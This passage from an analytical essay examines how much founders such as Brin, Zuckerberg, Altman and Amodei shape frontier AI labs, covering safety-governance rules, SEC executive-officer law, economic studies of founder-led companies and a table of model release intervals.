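Google's rules are the only ones of the five that, as written, give founders no part in the approval. Brin could still influence the people who give it, for the same reasons that engineers listen to him.

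Anthropic's 2024 framework also required Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan to tell the board and the trust about a decision before acting on it. The board had to approve changes to the framework after consulting the trust. This gave outsiders a say over the rules, but in February 2026 Anthropic still withdrew its commitment to pause.

OpenAI changed its management of safety in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. This could involve safety staff during training, when they can influence a model more than in the last weeks before a release. But the same person now has to produce better models and decide how strongly to object to their faults. If the two teams had separate executives, a disagreement between them would reach Altman or Brockman.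 A shared boss can settle it before either founder hears of it.

The safety team could still speak publicly after the change. Two months later its head, Saachi Jain, explained why OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company had just been through the Hugging Face break-in, and the arrangement will face a harder test when a flawed model is commercially urgent and there has been no recent incident.

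### California's law and the EU code

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must describe the internal governance that will make staff carry out the framework, and review their risk assessments when deciding on a release. The law does not specify who makes the release decision, so a company can leave it to a founder.

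The law does give some employees a way to raise concerns without going through the founder. A developer must let staff who work on serious risks report concerns anonymously, and must pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. A safety researcher who believed that a founder had skipped a required review could therefore tell the board without first getting another executive's help, which OpenAI's directors needed in 2023. The law also forbids retaliation.

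The fines are small, at up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

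Three months later OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's main framework. The new framework leaves out the part that makes the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who advise Altman on risks, responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If Not For Private Gain is right, OpenAI could drop its most important internal check on a release without violating the framework that California enforces.

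The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more detailed requirements for who is responsible for what inside the company. A developer that signs the safety chapter has to assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or a suitable independent body. It also has to name people to manage those risks, others to support and monitor that work, and someone to check independently that it is done properly. The developer has to give all of them enough money, staff and access to information.

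OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which also binds those that do not sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

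Any board has reason to take the code seriously, but it does not give the oversight committee a veto over releases. A founder who is chief executive can comply by letting the committee see the evidence and then making the decision himself.

### Whether Brin is an executive officer

Most of these rules impose duties on companies and people with titles, and Brin has no executive title. American securities law depends less on titles. Rule 3b-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a company's executive officers as its president, the vice-presidents in charge of its main divisions or functions, other officers who make policy, and "any other person who performs similar policy making functions" for the company. Alphabet does not list Brin as an executive officer, but he would be one under this rule if he made policy for the company.

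Insiders' accounts of his part in Gemini's strategy and computing budget are some evidence that he makes policy. Gemini is now central to Search and to the cloud business, so a decision about how to divide its chips could affect the whole of Alphabet. A rule that covers anyone who makes policy would also have little purpose if a company could avoid it by not giving someone a title. In *SEC v. Enterprises Solutions* (2001), a federal court in New York treated a consultant without an executive title as an officer of a company he had largely run.

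The opposing argument is that Brin advises while Pichai and Kavukcuoglu decide. A federal court in Washington drew this distinction in *SEC v. Prince* (2013). It rejected the SEC's claim that an influential employee of the software company Integral Systems was an undisclosed executive officer, because he had helped to shape policy but others had made it. Brin is also a director, and directors are supposed to discuss strategy.

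On the public evidence, Alphabet has the better case for not treating him as an executive officer. He urged staff to concentrate on Gemini, but that does not show that he made the decisions, and only one source says he redirected computing power. Emails showing that managers treated his wishes as instructions would change this assessment. Alphabet's board initially judges who counts as an executive officer. The SEC could challenge that judgement, but there is no public sign that it has tried.

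Outsiders would learn less from winning such a challenge than they might hope. Brin already reports his trades in Alphabet stock because he is a director, and he draws only a token salary. Alphabet would have to list him as an executive officer and subject him to its rules for recovering wrongly awarded bonuses. But it would not have to disclose which projects got chips because he asked, or whether he had argued for releasing a model that the testers wanted to hold back.

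## Do founders make a measurable difference

Google's history cannot show how Gemini would have turned out without Brin. Economists address this kind of problem by comparing many companies, some run by their founders and some not. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) notes that they still disagree considerably about whether founders help. Even so, their comparisons are a better guide to what to expect at an AI lab than any single success or failure.

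### Share prices and spending

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) followed 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002, including 361 that had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. Fahlenbrach calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares every July in all the companies then run by a founder. He compared this with the expected return on shares of similar size, price and recent performance.

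With each company counted equally, the founders' companies returned 8.3% a year more than expected. The advantage was 5.8% without technology companies and 4.4% after allowing for many other differences, including industry and how much stock the chief executive owned.

The high share returns mean that founders did better than investors expected in the 1990s, which need not happen again. They don't directly measure how well founders managed. If investors had known in 1993 that founders ran better companies, they would already have paid more for the shares, and later returns would have been ordinary. Fahlenbrach found the size of the effect hard to explain, and he cites an earlier study of 47 founder-led companies that found no overall effect between 1980 and 1991.

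His figures on spending are more relevant to an AI lab. He found that companies where a founder handed over to someone else had spent about 22% more on research and development under the founder, and 38% more on capital projects. Zuckerberg's readiness to commit $100 billion or more to chips before seeing the models fits that pattern. But founders often leave when a company has less left to build, so some of the spending might have fallen even if they had stayed.

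Causation may also run in reverse, with good results keeping founders in the job. To address this, Fahlenbrach used two facts that affect whether a founder is still in charge but should not otherwise affect results: whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public, and whether it dated from before 1940, in which case he assumed its founders were dead. Founder-run companies still had higher market values relative to their assets. However, the company's name may not be a sound test, because people who name a company after themselves may well be unusual in other ways.

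Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, used the number of people who had founded a company and the proportion of them who had died to study how having a founder as chief executive affects performance. Unexpectedly, they found strong evidence that good performance made a founder less likely to remain chief executive, perhaps because a company that is doing well is easier to hand over. This effect would make founders look worse than they are in a simple comparison between companies run by founders and other companies.

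### Management and control

Founders look much less impressive in studies of how companies are run. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) used a survey of manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees in 32 countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how they tracked production, set targets and promoted people, then scored 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the company's results.

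Companies that a founder owned and ran scored 2.52 on average for their management practices, against 2.95 for the rest. About two-thirds of the gap within countries disappeared once Bennett and colleagues allowed for size, industry, age, the education of the workforce and differences between interviews. The founders' companies were also 9.4% less productive than others with similar staff, equipment and materials, but weak management practices accounted for only about an eighth of that shortfall.

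A smaller group of companies was surveyed more than once, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Scores rose significantly at the 167 that began under a founder and then changed ownership type, but not at other companies that changed ownership. Scores rose most where the founder remained the main owner but an outside manager became chief executive. Page and Brin did much the same in 2019, when they kept their votes and left Pichai in charge.

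Bennett and colleagues caution that these results don't prove cause, since owners choose when to sell. The survey also scores firms on practices that matter in a factory, so a lab where researchers can use chips without asking permission, as at DeepSeek, might get a low mark for monitoring and still do excellent research.

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He scored each one from 0 to 2 for founder control, with one point if a founder was chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He then compared companies with themselves over time, using the half that had answered more than once.

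Each extra point went with a fall of 0.158 in the natural logarithm of the company's value. The value is therefore multiplied by

e^(−0.158) ≈ 0.854

which is a fall of 14.6%. Wasserman reports it as 17.1%, but that is how much more a company is worth when its founder has given up a point. The same correction turns his other main estimate, from all the companies, from 22.0% into 18.0%. The pattern was absent in companies up to two years old and clear from the third year on.

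Wasserman explains that founders have to trade control for money and talented people. A founder who refuses keeps control but has fewer resources to build the company. The trade also makes it hard to tell whether giving up control raises a company's value, because a start-up whose product suddenly takes off will attract investors who value it highly and demand board seats.

This explanation applies poorly to the richest AI companies. Zuckerberg can spend Meta's advertising profits without giving up any voting power, and Sutskever raised about $3 billion largely on his reputation. It applies better to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders needed enormous sums from outsiders and accepted governing bodies that can, at least formally, replace them.

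### Sudden deaths

The cleanest way to measure a leader's effect is to study companies whose chief executive died suddenly. Boards usually replace chief executives for reasons connected with the company's results, but the timing of a sudden death, such as in a car crash, is unlikely to depend on those results. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) identifies 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly.

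After a sudden death, share prices fell on average about 1% more than expected over four days, which could easily be chance. But some companies' prices moved much more, falling by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rising by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors thought some of these companies had lost someone valuable and others were better off without someone they could not remove.

The gap in share-price reactions between younger and older chief executives was widest for founders. Shares fell 5.9% after the deaths of founders under 59 and rose 7.0% after the deaths of founders over 65, the cutoffs for the youngest and oldest thirds of all the chief executives. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad founders. The founders running frontier labs would all fall in the youngest group, since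 the oldest, Musk, is 55. This is only mildly reassuring, because a sample of 152 deaths includes few founders in each age group.

Investors' reactions predicted failure fairly well. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

The price changes also varied with a company's size and how recently it had gone public. Prices fell 6.7% at the smallest third of companies but rose 1.6% at the largest third. They fell 4.0% at companies that had gone public within the previous six years but rose 0.7% at those that had been public longer. Anthropic's recent listing therefore suggests that Amodei matters more, while its very large size suggests the opposite. For a company like Alphabet, both findings suggest that one person matters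 less.

*Founder CEOs and innovation* (Lee, Kim and Bae, 2020) used CEOs' sudden deaths between 1979 and 2002 to study their effect on companies' inventions. When a professional manager replaced a founder, the company's patent count, weighted by later citations, fell by 43.8%. Companies led by founders produced more of both the best and the worst patents. Inventors also tended to leave after a founder was replaced. DeepMind could face the same risk now that Hassabis has given up the top job, though he can still ask people to stay.

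A fall of 43.8% is very large, and patents are a poor measure of an AI lab's output, much of which stays secret or appears in papers. Still, *The Power of Calling* found a similar pattern at 200 small and medium-sized Chinese technology companies, where founders had a stronger positive relationship with innovation than other chief executives. Those companies are more like DeepSeek than Google. The study also compares different companies, without a sudden event to separate cause from effect.

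The losses are greatest at young, small companies. Becker and Hvide followed businesses for up to four years after the founder died. By then, sales were 60% lower and employment 17% lower, according to Outlook Business' *The founder factor*. When the founder of such a business dies, it may lose the only person who knew its customers. These losses are weak evidence of how much one more senior person adds to a company with thousands of researchers.

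### Founders who come back

Founders' deaths show what a company loses when a founder leaves, but Brin came back. Companies that bring back a former chief executive usually do badly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* compared 167 returning chief executives with more than 6,000 others at large and medium-sized American companies between 1992 and 2017. Annual stock performance was 10.1% lower under the returning chief executives.

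Founders made up 4% of all the chief executives but 44% of those who returned to the job. Most of these roughly 73 founders did particularly badly. Jerry Yang at Yahoo and Michael Dell were more typical than Steve Jobs, who famously succeeded at Apple. Google is also on the article's list of companies that brought back a former chief executive, because Page took the job again in 2011.

Boards tend to call a former leader when the company is in trouble, so poor results are to be expected. The researchers therefore compared returning leaders with other people hired in a crisis, and the returning leaders still did worse. This comparison helps, but some crises are worse than others. Fortune (2020) noted that A.G. Lafley at Procter & Gamble and Steve Ells at Chipotle both came back to unusually hard problems. One of the researchers, Travis Howell, told the magazine that rehiring a former chief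 executive is a failure of succession planning. A board that does so may have had no better candidate, and anyone else it hired could have done even worse.

The article gives two reasons for the founders' poor record. They often lack the administrative skills that a large company needs, and their knowledge goes out of date, which did the most harm in fast-changing industries. Brin largely avoids the first problem because Pichai and Kavukcuoglu do the managing. He is more exposed to the second because few subjects have changed as fast as AI did while he was away. Working on the code and sitting with the Gemini team are sensible ways to bring his knowledge up to date.

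### Why the studies disagree

Some of the findings that seem to conflict can both be true. A founder who dislikes formal targets might get a low management score and also let researchers pursue the unusual ideas that lead to the best and worst patents. Neither result measures how well shareholders did, which depends on the price they paid for their shares.

The two studies do differ on research spending. Fahlenbrach found that founders spent more, while Lee and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The studies covered different companies and years, and Fahlenbrach's founders mostly left by choice or at the board's insistence, whereas those in the other study died. If founders tend to step down as growth slows, Fahlenbrach's method would show a drop in spending that a study of deaths would not.

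The founders still in charge are also a selected group. Suppose 100 companies start with a founder in charge, and 50 do well and 50 badly for reasons unrelated to the founder. Boards then remove 10 founders from the successful companies and 40 from the failing ones. Of the 50 companies still led by founders, 40 are doing well, or 80%, compared with 20% of the other companies. A researcher who compared the two groups at this point would find a large apparent benefit from founders, even though they had made no difference.

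If boards behave as Adams and colleagues found, and founders are more likely to hand over control when things go well, founders will be left running more of the weaker companies, which makes them look harmful. Comparisons of frontier labs also have a selection problem, because a lab whose founder made bad choices usually drops out of the group before any comparison is made.

### The release record

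The AI companies' release dates allow a crude test. If hands-on founders speed up the work, the time between major models should shrink after they get involved. The table lists the first model of each new generation since 2023, using the companies' announcement dates. The intervals run from one general release to the next, meaning a release open to the public or to any paying customer.

| Generation | Restricted release | General release | Days since last general release | Founder involvement since the previous generation |
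|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 1 | None | 6 December 2023 | First | Brin back by summer 2023 |
| Gemini 2 | None | 11 December 2024 | 371 | No marked change |
| Gemini 3 | None | 18 November 2025 | 342 | Brin's memo, February 2025 |
| Gemini 4 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 329 | Brin's push from spring 2026; Hassabis steps back in August |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | None | 14 March 2023 | First | Altman in charge |
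| GPT-5 | None | 7 August 2025 | 877 | Altman dismissed and reinstated, November 2023 |
| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026, businesses first | Phased, after the businesses | At least 392 | Brockman takes over products, July 2026 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 | None | None | Amodei in charge |
| Claude 2 | None | 11 July 2023 | First | No marked change |
| Claude 3 | None | 4 March 2024 | 237 | No marked change |
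| Claude 4 | None | 22 May 2025 | 444 | No marked change |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | June 2026, safer version | 375 to 404 | No marked change |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | None | None | Zuckerberg chief executive |
| Llama 2 | None | 18 July 2023 | First | No marked change |
| Llama 3 | None | 18 April 2024 | 275 | No marked change |
| Llama 4 | None | 5 April 2025 | 352 | No marked change |
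| Muse | None | 8 April 2026 | 368 | Zuckerberg takes direct charge from April 2025 |

There are 15 general releases and five restricted ones. Restricted releases were common in early 2023, disappeared for more than two years and came back in 2026, when three of the four companies used them. The result therefore depends on whether a gap ends when the first outside organisations get access to a model or when the public does. Anthropic's last gap is 314 to 343 days if it ends when the first outside organisations got Mythos, and about two months longer if it ends when the public did. At Google the difference is 13 days.

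Counting by numbered generation, Google has released a new Gemini model about once a year since Brin returned, with each gap slightly shorter than the one before. The latest gap, between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, was nearly a year, and insiders describe Brin as deeply involved for much of it. Because the earlier gaps were longer, the length of this one is weak evidence against the idea that he speeds up releases.

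The trend depends on which releases count as flagships. Many people would include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became generally available on 17 June 2025. If it counts, Google took only 154 days to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3, and the 329 days from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 are a sharp slowdown. Also counting the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro would split that longer gap.

OpenAI's figures have the same weakness, because the company released GPT-4o and its first reasoning models during the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Version numbers are partly marketing, and a company can shorten the gap between generations by giving new whole numbers to more of its models.

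### Testing Zuckerberg's takeover

Meta offers the clearest before-and-after comparison because Zuckerberg's role changed on a fairly definite date. Meta took 352 days to get from Llama 3 to Llama 4, and 368 days to get from Llama 4 to Muse Spark after he stepped in. The 16-day difference is not credible evidence that he slowed the company down.

A fairer test would subtract industry-wide changes. The table below uses the change between each rival's last two intervals as a guide to how Meta's might have changed without him.

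| Rival used for comparison | Change in the rival's interval | Meta's apparent slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 days shorter | 29 days |
| Anthropic | 40 to 69 days shorter | 56 to 85 days |
| OpenAI | Up to 485 days shorter | Up to 501 days |

Zuckerberg's involvement delayed Meta by anywhere from a month to well over a year, depending on which rival Meta is compared with. None of the three rivals is a good comparison. Google also had a founder at work, and OpenAI's figure comes from the unusual wait for GPT-5.

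There are so few frontier AI companies that even a perfect result would be weak evidence that founders make a difference. Suppose one founder out of four steps in and that company then improves the most. If founders had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in four. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or less, which would require at least 20 comparable companies if only one founder stepped in, and there are fewer than 20 frontier labs in the world.

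*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), a study of all Hungarian companies from 1992 to 2022, checks this kind of comparison by comparing real changes of chief executive with invented ones, assigned at random to companies that kept the same leader. If company results also seem to improve after the invented changes, the researcher is measuring something other than leadership.

The same test works on the release table. No founder took over Anthropic's research just after Claude 4, but the company's next release interval was at least 40 days shorter than the one before. If someone claimed that a founder had taken over then, the table would seem to support the claim, with an improvement three times the size of Google's 13 days.

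Quality might be a better measure than speed, since Zuckerberg replaced the team because Llama 4 was poor, not because it was late. But judging founders by model quality risks confusing cause and effect. Bad results led to Zuckerberg's intense involvement, so anyone comparing the labs in mid-2025 might have concluded that his involvement had caused the weak model.

Anyone who looked a year later could make the opposite mistake. A lab's position depends partly on lasting strengths, such as its people and chips, and partly on luck, such as a design that fails at full size. Bad luck seldom repeats itself exactly, so a lab that has just done unusually badly will tend to do better next time. If r is the correlation between one model's standing and the next's, and a lab is x points from the average now, then

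expected standing next time = r × x

Suppose, hypothetically, that the correlation between the scores of a company's successive models is 0.6, and that Llama 4 scored 20 points below the average of its rivals. The next model should then score about 12 points below average, even if nobody new took charge. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that 8-point gain would look like Zuckerberg's effect. The same problem arises for every founder who steps in after a failure, which is when most of them step in.

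Spending also makes a founder's effect hard to measure. Meta expects to spend 80% to 100% more on capital projects in 2026 than it did in 2025. Zuckerberg chose to spend that money, so subtracting its effect would remove part of what he did, but leaving it in would credit him with results that any well-funded lab might have got. The right approach depends on whether another chief executive would have spent as much, which is impossible to tell from the release record.

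### From ordinary companies to AI labs

Founders produce more extreme results at ordinary companies, and of the findings on those companies, this is the most likely to hold at AI labs. Share prices moved furthest, up or down, when founders died, and founders' companies had more of the best and the worst patents. The labs' experience is at least consistent with this. Musk's companies have had a series of avoidable scandals, while Zuckerberg's gamble on a new team produced a successful agent and expensive models that still trail the leaders. A leader with less predictable results may suit a lab that is already losing, since it would earn little by playing safe and releasing a second-best model.

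The average effects are less useful. Wasserman's start-ups had a median of 26 full-time staff, and Bennett and colleagues left out companies with more than 5,000, whereas Google has around 200,000. The main studies also measure a founder's involvement by his formal position, not by how he spends his time. Most look only at whether he is chief executive, and Wasserman adds control of the board. These measures would not capture Brin's return to Google, because he took no executive post and already sat on the board. They would also show no change at Meta in 2025, because Zuckerberg had been chief executive all along.

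Share returns don't measure safety. They exclude harm to people who own no shares, and they may not reflect risks to shareholders either. If a founder skips a month of tests and this creates a 1% chance of disaster, nothing goes wrong in 99 cases out of 100. In those cases, the founder would look like the better manager in a study of share returns.
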